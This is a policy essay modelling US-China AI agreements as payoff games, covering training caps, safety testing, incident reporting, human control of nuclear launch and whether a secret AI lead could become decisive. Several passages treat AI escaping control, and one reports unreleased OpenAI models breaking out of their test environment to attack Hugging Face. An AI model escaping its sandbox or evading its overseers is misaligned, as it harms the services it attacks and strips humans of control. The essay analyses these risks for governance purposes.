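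Leaders might also accept that superintelligence is dangerous but think their own programme is safe. Suppose a state puts the chance of escape at 5 percent for its own system and 30 percent for its rival's. It then expects to gain 0.5 by breaking the pledge and sees its exposure as 1.95. If it had put both chances at 30 percent, it would have seen its exposure as 0.7. Fear of a disaster can thus become a reason to race, since each side may think the world would be safer if it won. Amodei's warning about the safety of Chinese projects contains some of this reasoning.

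Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that the Cold War attitude "Better dead than Red" could return. Officials who held it might knowingly accept a 10 percent or higher chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. In Papenhausen's model, this attitude makes suspicion more dangerous, because an official who regards defeat as almost as bad as extinction needs to be far more certain that the rival is complying before holding back. It does not make cheating more attractive when the rival is known to comply.

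A cheater also need not go all the way to superintelligence. In the models, a state either builds it or does not, but a real pledge would probably cap training, and a state could go slightly past the cap. Suppose that a cheater goes a fraction x of the way from the cap to superintelligence and gains the same fraction of the winner's prize, while the chance of escape is 20 percent multiplied by x². Going all the way still leaves the cheater worse off by 1, but going a quarter of the way carries a risk of only 1.25 percent and leaves it better off by about 0.13.

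These numbers are also invented, and the result depends on danger rising faster than advantage. If the two rose in proportion, a small violation would also leave the cheater worse off. But it seems at least as plausible that danger rises faster, since a slightly better model might be useful to an army without being much harder to control. The complying state loses about 0.36 in total from the small violation, compared with 2.6 from a complete breach. If danger does rise faster, fear of disaster would do more to prevent large violations than small ones, unless small ones accumulate. A state that repeatedly went slightly over each new cap could eventually build a large lead.

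### Control and military use

Loss of control is a danger to both states, but if a cheater keeps control of a better hacking model and uses it to attack its rival's power grid, only the rival suffers. In the payoffs above, the part of the victim's loss that comes from such deliberate use is (1−p)L, which grows as the cheater's system becomes safer.

Progress in AI safety therefore has a mixed effect on a training restraint. If researchers cut the chance of escape from 20 to 5 percent, the complying state's total loss from being cheated falls from 2.6 to 1.4. But exposure rises from 0.8 to 0.95, and the rival's temptation to cheat rises from −1 to 0.5, which turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. The threat of a shared disaster can be expected to do less to keep both sides honest as the technology becomes easier to control.

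The argument is also weak for much of the AI that armies want now. A model that coordinates drones or finds software vulnerabilities can give a cheater an advantage without any serious chance of causing extinction. Katzke and Futerman accept this difference. They think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart, and they confine their hopes to projects aimed at superintelligence.

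An assurance game can also arise without a risk of extinction. *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) uses the stag hunt to describe competition over AI in general. In Rousseau's parable, hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. According to Babic and Wong, the stag for Washington and Beijing is partly avoiding dangerous mistakes, such as overestimating a threat and escalating, or using AI recklessly in a conflict. The rest is the commercial gain from developing AI for the public's benefit.

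The argument depends on the kind of good AI is. A company can shut people out of a model, as OpenAI did with Chinese users, but one person's use does not leave less for anyone else. DeepSeek's openly released models, for example, are available to anyone who can run them. A race, by contrast, is a contest for something only one side can have.

That is a fair description of software, but it does not settle the payoffs. Two countries can run the same model at once, but only one can have military superiority over the other. Trade can make R, the payoff when both comply, exceed T, the payoff from cheating on a state that complies, and then neither side wants to cheat. How much a cheated state loses depends on what the cheater does with its advantage. If the cheater only keeps some profits to itself, the victim misses the gains from cooperation and the smaller payoff it could have secured alone,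 so its exposure is small. If the cheater uses the advantage to coerce its rival, exposure could be as large as in any of the race models, however much both sides would have gained from trade.

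## The view that some pledges are worth keeping alone

Some precautions benefit a country even if its rival ignores them. A government that has its own companies' models checked for dangerous flaws protects its own people and networks first. Sheehan (2026), a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, bases a policy on this in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. He thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now, but that both countries could still reduce the risks on parallel tracks, each for its own security and "regardless of what the other does".

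The Washington think tank IFP uses a similar standard to choose policies on AI that automates AI research. It wants measures that are useful even if the feared risks never appear, and that do not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.

### When complying alone pays

Suppose that a state's tests bring it a benefit b at home, because its own models cause fewer accidents and do less harm in the wrong hands. The tests cost c in staff and computing. If the rival skips its tests, the complying state also loses ground worth d. When the rival does test, the state gains e, because fewer dangers reach it from abroad. With P, the payoff when neither side tests, set at zero, the other payoffs are:

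- R = b + e − c
- T = e + d
- S = b − c − d

Exposure is therefore c + d − b. The pledge is worth keeping alone if b, the benefit at home, is at least c + d, the full loss from complying while the rival cheats.

If b is 3, c is 0.5, d is 1 and e is 4, exposure is −1.5, so the state does better by testing, whether or not its rival tests. It still loses 5 in total if its rival cheats. An untested Chinese model that escaped into American networks could do great damage, but the United States would not have prevented that by skipping its own tests.

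If both countries have the same values, temptation equals exposure, so neither wants to break a pledge that is worth keeping alone. But a government that believes its own models are already safe will estimate a smaller b and may cheat on a pledge its rival is willing to keep.

A state can also make itself more vulnerable by relying on the other side's tests. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, suggests that the two countries could approve common standards under which each accepts assessments done in the other. If the United States let in Chinese models on the strength of Chinese certificates, false certificates would cause it avoidable harm. It can limit this harm by running its own tests on the models that Chinese companies release openly. China is less able to do this because the leading American companies keep their best models closed.

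### What each country already tests

A testing pledge would require developers to check their most capable models for harmful abilities before release. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, lists writing attack code, spreading dangerous knowledge, deceiving and manipulating. Sheehan adds discovering new pathogens and evading a human operator's control.

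American companies already do some of this voluntarily. By May 2026, every major American lab had agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing centre examine models before release, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), and the centre had completed more than 40 assessments. In June, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which created a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. Developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to the most capable models before other trusted partners receive them. The administration had still not published the resulting framework by mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

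Sheehan writes that over four years China's regulators have built up mandatory registration and testing of models without dramatically slowing innovation. This suggests that a country loses little by imposing such requirements, but the early rules mainly covered content that AI spread online, and checking a chatbot's political answers is much easier than finding out whether a model can escape control.

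Chinese institutions have only recently begun to address the more extreme dangers of AI. In February 2026, a state think tank added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from a national standards committee, calls for watching whether self-improving AI will exceed what humans can foresee and control. Neither document by itself requires companies to run such tests before release. Outsiders also see little of what Chinese companies do privately. One commenter on *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* guessed that there is less than a one in five chance that DeepSeek runs state-of-the-art tests for dangerous abilities.

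Both governments have adopted some testing without a treaty, which supports the view that testing is worth doing for its domestic benefits. This doesn't show that either would accept longer or more demanding tests on its own.

### What testing alone costs

The complying state probably loses the most through delay. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

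Washington argued over the same question in 2026. A May draft of Trump's executive order gave the government up to 90 days to review AI models, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The White House postponed the signing over fears for American competitiveness and then settled on 30 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The dispute is about as close as the public record comes to an estimate of how long a testing period officials think is too long.

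The table compares these periods with the American lead over China, using McGuire's estimate of eight months and the three months at the low end of Chinese estimates.

| Testing period | Share of an eight-month lead | Share of a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week (Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5) | 3% | 8% |
| 14 days (some in industry) | 6% | 15% |
| 20 business days (EU code) | 11% | 31% |
| 30 days (June order) | 12% | 33% |
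| 90 days (May draft) | 37% | 99% |

These shares probably overstate the loss. A company can train its next model while testers examine the last one, and under the June order the government has access during the wait. The delay also need not grow with each release. If every American model comes out 30 days late, American users stay 30 days behind where they would have been.

Even a longer delay at one company may do little to slow AI development overall. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to improve safety and security, and Amodei may extend the delay if progress falls short (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modeled the delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities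 by a median of two to three days. A delay that bound every American company would presumably set the United States back further.

Public spending is small. The Commerce Department's centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). IFP wants Congress to give the centre at least $84 million. Companies also have to supply computing power and staff to supervise the testers, and Charnock and colleagues warn that few people may have experience with the necessary safeguards.

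A company that finds a dangerous ability in its model may also remove it. The Chinese company Moonshot took cyberattack material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the new one kept most of the gain. Unlike a filter on the public version, removing an ability in training also denies it to the company's own government.

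Short tests also find less. Charnock and colleagues write that testers with one to three weeks can often identify only obvious vulnerabilities, because they have no time to design new methods or repeat failed runs. A short test therefore lowers b as well as d, so advocates of testing cannot assume both the small burden of a one-week check and the protection of a thorough one.

### Helping the rival to be careful

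Sheehan proposes that, beyond testing separately, American and Chinese officials exchange ways of detecting and reducing dangerous abilities, since an accident in either country could spread to the other. He gives the example of a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, which the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt.

This does not depend on trust. A Chinese official who says China takes a risk "very seriously" may be lying, but Sheehan thinks a detailed conversation often reveals whether the other side has thought about the problem and worked on safeguards. Without such information, each government will assume its rival is racing recklessly. He also opposes trading safety promises for looser American export controls, because a country that takes precautions only as a concession is unlikely to carry them out well.

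A pledge has limited value if both sides would have done the same things without it. Its main benefits would then be the information the two sides exchange and any extra testing one side does after learning from the other. Sheehan admits that this may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

Sharing a safety method is also a different decision from using it at home. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites the precedent of the permissive action link, a device that guards against unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union to make accidental or rogue launches less likely. It withheld the technology from Pakistan, partly because American officials feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness.

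RAND's commentary finds the same difficulty in AI. Developers can use human ratings to train a model to follow either democratic values or Communist Party ideology. Tests of hacking ability can be used to train models that hack better. Research into how models work internally has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which would especially help Chinese companies that are short of advanced chips. More reliable AI is also more likely to end up in military systems. RAND therefore considers it safer to discuss risk management, warning signs, and how to run a safety institute than to share technical methods.

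*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) recommends that both countries publish their latest research on alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend) and control. It argues that the United States might benefit from publishing even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could build the methods into models that people download worldwide. It also says that these methods give no lasting competitive advantage.

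RAND's example of research that led to more efficient designs counts against that last claim, at least as a general rule. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would eventually discover most of these methods, but thinks a lead of months could still matter. Publication seems easiest to defend for methods that fix a known danger and add little capability, which is close to Sheehan's condition. Testing at home can be worthwhile even where sharing the test is not, so a pledge should treat testing and sharing as separate duties.

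### Why incident reports are different

A pledge to report AI accidents to one's own government is clearly worth keeping even if the rival breaks it, because regulators learn what went wrong and can warn other companies. All three Chinese AI regulations in force in January 2025 required some form of incident reporting, according to RAND, which suggests that American officials could learn from China's experience.

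Reporting an incident to a rival is much riskier. Suppose the United States tells China about every serious failure while China conceals its own. Chinese officials would learn which American safeguards fail, how quickly companies notice and perhaps which networks are open to attack. The United States would learn nothing in return, and might take China's silence to mean that Chinese models were safer. A state that complies alone could be worse off than if neither side reported anything.

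The United States would benefit from warning China if American AI models broke into a Chinese network, even if China never gave such a warning itself. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If such models got into a Chinese network, a quick warning might stop Beijing from treating the intrusion as a deliberate American attack.

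A pledge could keep this benefit while reducing the complying state's other exposure. It could require reports only of incidents that have crossed a border or might soon, leaving out failures that a company contained in its own laboratory. The first alert could give only the time, the kind of system, the foreign networks at risk and whether the incident is over. An explanation of the underlying flaw could wait until the company had repaired it.

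The levels of disclosure that Charnock and colleagues designed for outside testers offer a starting point. For safety measures, the lowest level covers lists of safeguards, types of incident tracked and known vulnerabilities. Higher levels add the thresholds at which filters respond and finally the filters themselves. A rival government should get less than the lowest level, because a list of known vulnerabilities would help an attacker. Confidentiality agreements protect companies from careless testers, but an American company could hardly enforce one against Chinese intelligence.

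The Center for American Progress wants American officials to brief their Chinese counterparts on the Hugging Face attack and take questions. OpenAI had already disclosed the attack, so a briefing would reveal less than reporting a secret incident would, as long as the officials withheld any weakness that still existed.

### When a test becomes a ban

A country loses little by testing its models only if the tests do not delay releases for long. The June order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them for weeks. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 on June 26 at the government's request and received approval for a broad release on July 8, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).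 Stratfor warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies develop and sell competing models abroad.

In the example above, complying alone is no longer worthwhile once the competitive cost d rises above 2.5. If failed tests kept models off the market for months and d reached 6, exposure and temptation would both be 3.5, and the pledge would become a prisoner's dilemma.

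The benefit at home may rise too, because a model that fails testing would probably have done harm. How much it rises depends on the danger. If a Chinese company openly releases a model with the same hacking ability, keeping an American model off the market no longer keeps that ability from criminals, and the United States gives up the sales for little benefit. But if testers find that an American model is likely to escape its developer's control, holding it back prevents that accident whatever China releases. Blocking a release alone is therefore easier to justify to prevent loss of control than to prevent misuse.

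A state also loses less from a ban on release than from a ban on use. The government may still use a model that the public cannot buy, so the loss is mainly commercial. The loss would be greater if companies had to pass tests before using a new model for their own research. Suppose a lab takes 12 weeks to build each model and then waits four weeks before using it to build the next. It finishes three models in 48 weeks, while a rival that skips the tests finishes four, and the gap keeps growing. The pledge would then act as a limit on training and leave the complying state just as exposed to a hidden race.

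*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released, so a check just before launch would have come too late.

Negotiators could separate the duty to test models from the duty to block those that fail. A state would lose fairly little by keeping, on its own, a pledge to run specified tests within 30 days that left the decision on release to each government. A clause that automatically blocked any model that failed would need a much stronger case, and probably some way to check that the other side was blocking its models too.

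## Human control of nuclear launch

A pledge to keep people in charge of nuclear launch also seems worth honoring even if the rival breaks it, at least for a country whose weapons would survive a surprise attack. The reasons have more to do with submarines and missile flight times than with AI.

### What each country had already decided

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary made the same point. The American text doesn't define human control. Even so, *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) calls the agreement the most significant advance from the two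 countries' AI talks up to then.

The United States had already largely committed itself to human control of nuclear launch. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. US Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, which Biden signed into law five weeks after Lima, provides that the use of AI should not compromise the principle that "positive human actions" are needed to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. The section's requirements do not depend on China's conduct.

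China had not made such a statement before Lima, according to USIP, a peace institute that Congress funds. But China has said since 1964 that it would never use nuclear weapons first. That policy is consistent with human control of launch, because a country that plans only to retaliate has less need to launch within minutes.

Brookings argues that each country had its own reasons for keeping humans in control, and that neither's decision depended on the other's acceptance. On this account, they negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. The American record supports this well, but the claim about China is more of an inference because Beijing first stated the policy alongside Washington. If Brookings is right about both countries, this is a harmony game, in which each government thinks human control is better for itself whatever the other does.

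### What a cheater could gain

If China secretly let an AI system decide when to launch, it might gain speed. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, described the Soviet system's timings in an interview for Hines, Mishulovich and Shull's *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), a study for the Pentagon. Satellites would detect an attack about 30 minutes before impact, and radar would confirm it about 14 minutes before impact. An order took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, and the missiles could be ready in 60 seconds. That left the leaders more than 10 minutes to decide, so nearly all the time a machine could save would come from the time they had to think.

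Those minutes matter to a state that has to launch before the enemy's missiles land, but much less to an attacker, who chooses when to begin. Automating the decision would not make China's missiles faster or more accurate, or help China find American submarines.

The other possible gain is the ability to retaliate even after the leadership has been killed. The Soviet Union built a system known as Perimeter, or the Dead Hand, for this purpose. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes a test in November 1984. The general staff activated a radio station by sending it part of the launch codes, and the station ordered the launch of a communications rocket. The rocket relayed the order to a missile based in Kazakhstan, which then launched. In a real war, the station would act if it lost contact with the general staff and its instruments detected nuclear explosions nearby. Blair says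 that a small team would carry out some mechanical steps and that the rest was automatic.

Others who knew the system disagree about how automatic it was:

- Korobushin said in 1992 that sensors for light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the rockets without anyone pushing a button, but that the system was off and would be activated only in a crisis.
- Viktor Surikov, who said he and his staff had designed the trigger, told Hines and colleagues nine months later that the head of the general staff had rejected it, on Korobushin's own advice, and that it "was never realized".
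- General Andrian Danilevich said the Soviets stopped developing automatic triggers because they were too dangerous and unreliable. Several other officials said the trigger was deployed, according to Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.
- The journalist Nicholas Thompson, in a radio interview published by KPBS (2009), said that Perimeter would pass the power to launch to a junior official in a bunker.

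Perimeter's relay rockets were almost certainly real, and in all accounts of a working system, someone in authority had to switch it on first. It is unclear whether the system could then launch missiles without further human action. Perimeter is therefore a good precedent for automating the transmission of a launch order but a doubtful one for automating the decision to launch. Even the most automatic version would check only whether nuclear weapons had exploded and whether headquarters still answered.

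The Soviets also kept Perimeter secret, even from their own arms negotiators. An enemy cannot be deterred by a system it doesn't know about, so a state that secretly breaks this pledge gives up most of the benefit of doing so. Thompson thinks the Soviets had another purpose, to calm themselves. Leaders who knew that retaliation was certain could wait to see whether an alarm was real, which Thompson thinks made the United States safer too.

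A state can also prepare for the loss of its leaders without breaking the pledge. Blair writes that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. The United States also kept a command post in the air throughout the Cold War. It had its own communications rockets, but using them required an active human decision, according to The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger*. Delegating launch authority to officers has its own dangers, but a state that does so gains little from automating the decision.

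### Why the complying state loses little

A simple model shows what this means for the state that keeps its word. Let g be the amount by which automation lowers the chance that an enemy attacks on purpose. Let a be the chance of accidental war that each automated system adds. An accident harms both countries, whichever system causes it. If R, the payoff when both keep humans in charge, is zero, the other payoffs are:

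- T = g − a
- P = g − 2a
- S = −a

In the table, one point stands for one chance in 100,000 of nuclear war in a given year. The numbers are invented. The first state has forces that would survive a first strike, while the second could lose most of its weapons.

| | Formula | Survivable forces (g=1, a=10) | Vulnerable forces (g=50, a=10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation (T−R) | g − a | −9 | 40 |
| Exposure (P−S) | g − a | −9 | 40 |
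| Total loss (R−S) | a | 10 | 10 |

The first column describes a country, such as the United States, with missile submarines hidden at sea. It can wait until it knows what has happened and then retaliate. Its enemies know this, so automation does little more to deter them. If the United States discovered that China had automated its launch decisions, it would still do better to keep humans in charge of its own. It would lose 10 points from the Chinese breach, all from the higher risk of an accidental Chinese attack. Automating American launch decisions could not remove that risk and would add the risk of an accidental American attack. The combined risk might even exceed the sum of the two, if each system treated the other's preparations as an attack.

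In the second column, P is 30, so both states would be better off automating than keeping the pledge. A vulnerable state would have good reason not to sign.

The two countries may belong in different columns. Surikov said that knowledgeable Soviet leaders did not believe their forces could ride out an attack and respond effectively, which helps explain their interest in a Dead Hand. China has mobile missiles and some missile submarines, but it must also consider American missile defences. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) recounts that Trump announced a large expansion of those defences, the "Golden Dome", in January 2025. A Chinese planner who doubted that a few surviving missiles could get through might be tempted to automate launch. That would make cheating more likely, but American exposure would remain at −9.

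### The risk of an accident

The 10 points could easily be too low. *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (Podvig, 2006) lists false alarms and misread warning data as possible causes of an accidental launch by Russia or the United States. RAND lists a false signal from Russia's Dead Hand system, also called Perimeter, as one of three main paths to inadvertent nuclear war. Blair thought nobody could know how large this risk was, but that it clearly rose in a crisis, when the Soviets would have switched Perimeter on.

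In June 1980, a faulty computer component made American warning displays show missiles that did not exist. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* explains that officers at the lower-level warning centres had two sets of displays, one with data straight from some of the sensors and the other with an analysis from NORAD, the North American air defence command. If either showed a threat, the four warning centres held a conference call. Software could compare the displays faster, but people can also decide to wait when the readings make no sense, including in situations that no programmer foresaw.

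Secrecy makes an accident more likely. If American leaders believe a person in Beijing will check every alarm, they may move bombers or hold exercises during a crisis. They would call these off if they knew the checks were automated.

### The argument for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019) make the best-known case for automation in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, arguing that new weapons are leaving presidents too little time to respond. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive and a submarine-launched one about 15, but a hypersonic cruise missile might take six. Stealthy cruise missiles could also destroy the command system before anyone noticed an attack. They suggest that the president could choose responses in advance, and that an AI system could then detect an attack, select the approved response and direct it. Such a system would go well beyond Perimeter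 because it would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons.

They also consider three alternatives. The United States could build forces able to absorb a first strike, adopt a policy of striking first on warning of an attack, or place its own fast weapons near its rivals to push them into arms control. They concede that the first option could deter an attack, but it would mean moving land-based missiles onto roads and railways, and accepting many American deaths and perhaps the loss of the country's leaders.

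The article is more cautious than its title. Lowther and McGiffin point out that AI mastered Go through repeated play, which is impossible in nuclear war. They say their main concern is the shrinking time for decisions, whichever solution the country chooses, and they expect AI to ease that problem only "to a small degree". O'Brien (2019) replied within a month, in *Whither Skynet?*, that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue".

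The argument is strongest on communications. Submarines may survive an attack but never receive a launch order, so a country with survivable weapons still can't be sure it could retaliate. Airborne command posts and officers with delegated launch authority reduce this problem but can't remove it.

The threat Lowther and McGiffin describe comes from fast missiles, which the pledge doesn't limit. An American president would have the same six minutes to respond even if China kept humans in charge of its own launches. Their argument therefore gives a reason to doubt human control in general, but little reason to fear the effects of China secretly breaking the pledge.

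### What the pledge leaves out

The result depends on forces remaining hard to destroy. If AI made it much easier to find submarines and mobile launchers, a state could move from the first column of the table to the second. The Lima statement does nothing to prevent this, since a rival could use AI to search for submarines while keeping a human in charge of every launch.

The statement also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries remain free to use AI for early warning and for advising leaders, and the same section of American law that protects human decisions supports the use of AI in warning networks. A president who has six minutes to act on a machine's report of an attack is formally in control but may have little basis for disagreeing with it. Much of the accident risk could therefore arise even if neither country cheats.

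What counts as a human decision is also unclear. If a leader approves a list of responses in January and a machine picks one in June, the government could claim that a person decided. The requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decision seems to rule this out for the United States, but the wording of the Lima sentence leaves room for argument.

### Is nuclear launch a class of one?

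McGuire is probably right that the two countries would not give up AI's advantages in much of conventional warfare. A country whose nuclear forces can survive a first strike loses little by taking a day to decide on retaliation, but a ship under missile attack may have only seconds to defend itself. A navy that required human approval for every interception could lose ships to one that didn't, so a state that kept a pledge to require it could lose a lot if its rival secretly cheated.

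The Shenzhen understanding on military AI concerns military decisions in general, but it does not belong to the class because neither side has given up the advantages McGuire has in mind. An army could keep humans involved in every major action and still use AI to find targets and steer drones. Bessent told CNBC that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*).

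More pledges of this kind might be possible within the nuclear field. Perry World House thinks there may be more room for agreement on issues that involve both AI and nuclear weapons than on other issues in either area. One candidate is a rule requiring a person to use a second, independent sensor to check any AI warning of an attack before the warning reaches the president. A country that can safely wait for that check would lose very little by following the rule even if its rival did not, and it would have fewer false alarms.

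## Whether a secret AI lead could be decisive

The case for human control of nuclear launch depends on nuclear weapons that can survive a surprise attack. Those weapons also limit how much a state could lose by complying with a pledge to restrain AI training, because a rival that secretly built much better AI would still have to fear retaliation. People who expect the largest losses from a broken pledge think AI could remove that limit.

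In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this worst case a "decisive strategic advantage". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes his definition, a level of technological and other advantages that allows "complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which also requires that the holder can keep its position indefinitely. A rival acting deliberately could hardly push S, the payoff for complying alone, any lower.

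Even a small chance of domination can make up most of a state's exposure. Suppose a state would lose 100 if it were dominated. The chance of that is 10 percent if it complies while its rival cheats, and 4 percent if both race, since a state that races can still be dominated. Domination then adds 6 to the state's exposure, the difference between expected losses of 10 and 4. If the chance when it complies is 20 percent instead, domination adds 16.

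The advantage is also relative to the rival's capabilities. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) applies this to AI: a very advanced system might give its owner a decisive advantage over rivals with today's models, but not over rivals only slightly behind. The outcome depends on the gap between the two sides when the leader acts, and on how much the leader has built by then.

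| Route to dominance | How long the lead must last | Physical build-up | Could it stay secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that speeds up AI research | Months, on the shortest estimates | Computing power, much of it already built | For a time |
| Cyberattack on command networks | Hours or days, after long preparation | Very little | Until someone finds it |
| Finding nuclear weapons with existing sensors | Long enough to trust the results and strike | Little beyond software | Quite possibly |
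| New sensors and missile defences | Years | Satellites, drones, interceptors | No |
| New conventional weapons | Probably years | Factories and trained units | In part |
| Faster economic growth | Years or longer | Much of an economy | No |

### Research that accelerates itself

The shortest estimates of a decisive lead come from people who expect AI to take over its own development. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion. In that time, AI systems could go from roughly human-level to substantially superhuman.

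Suppose a cheater's research becomes ten times as fast three months before its rival's does. In those three months, the cheater makes as much progress as it would have made in 30 months at the old pace. If its research only doubles in speed, the figure is six months. Either way, the rival is three calendar months behind, so the cheater has to do something decisive with its better models in that time.

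The faster progress that Amodei reported in September 2026 is evidence that such a loop has started, but it doesn't show how far the loop will run. *Against racing to AGI* treats this as a key uncertainty, because each jump in capability might be smaller than the last.

Automated research might also be easier to hide. A reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong argued that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AI systems replaced the human staff who know the secrets. The same reader thought a head start of years would definitely be enough to outgrow everyone else, and a few months might be enough.

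But armed forces have to absorb new technology before they can fight with it. For the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security figures, who often described adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared a military that can't absorb AI to someone sitting at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

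### Finding and destroying nuclear forces

In a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment discussed three ways to stop a country from retaliating. An attacker could destroy all its weapons at once in a "splendid first strike", disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build defences that stop whatever survives. They doubt that AI will make any of these reliable.

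Submarines are especially hard to find. They can hide in tens of millions of square miles of water that blocks radar, and they are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but missing even one submarine could be fatal because it can carry as many as 200 warheads. The defender can also jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers.

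Truck-mounted missile launchers look more vulnerable. The United States probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process, and AI is good at sorting through such data. China and Russia use these launchers and the United States doesn't, so a secret American lead in this area would endanger China more than a secret Chinese lead would endanger the United States. But the defender can respond cheaply by hanging netting over roads, building dummy launchers or driving the real ones faster.

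The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), stresses that nobody can rehearse such an attack, so thousands of uncertain steps would have to work the first time. An attacker with an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 300 targets would have only about a 5 percent chance of destroying them all. To have a 90 percent chance, it would need a 99.965 percent chance against each target. Real failures would be linked, which could help the attacker if one breakthrough exposed a whole fleet of submarines, or the defender if one mistaken assumption by the attacker left the fleet intact.

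A strike doesn't have to be certain to become tempting. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much victory must be worth before a first strike pays. If the strike succeeds with probability π, retaliation costs D, and the attack costs I to prepare, the prize must be worth more than

[I + (1−π)D] / π.

If I is ignored and D is 1,000, the prize must be worth more than 111 when the chance of success is 90 percent, but only just over 10 when it is 99 percent. The same paper assumes that a country that loses the race to AGI has no equivalent of a second strike. That assumption is disputed, and the paper's gloomier results for that race depend on it.

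Strategists also disagree about how many surviving weapons would make a strike a failure. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think even a tenth of an arsenal getting through would be devastating enough to deter an attack. American policy has long put more weight on limiting damage, since losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If that view is right, AI could give a state a large advantage well before it made a perfect strike possible.

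### Could AI make a disarming strike affordable?

Pimpale (2026) argues in detail in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that deterrence could fail. Pimpale thinks the main obstacle to a disarming strike has been cost, and that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper. If an offensive missile costs $1 million, an attacker can't afford to stop the missiles that survive its strike with interceptors that cost $10 million each, but it can with interceptors that cost $100,000. The attacker could also buy fleets of radar and laser satellites to search the oceans for submarines, and underwater drones to follow them.

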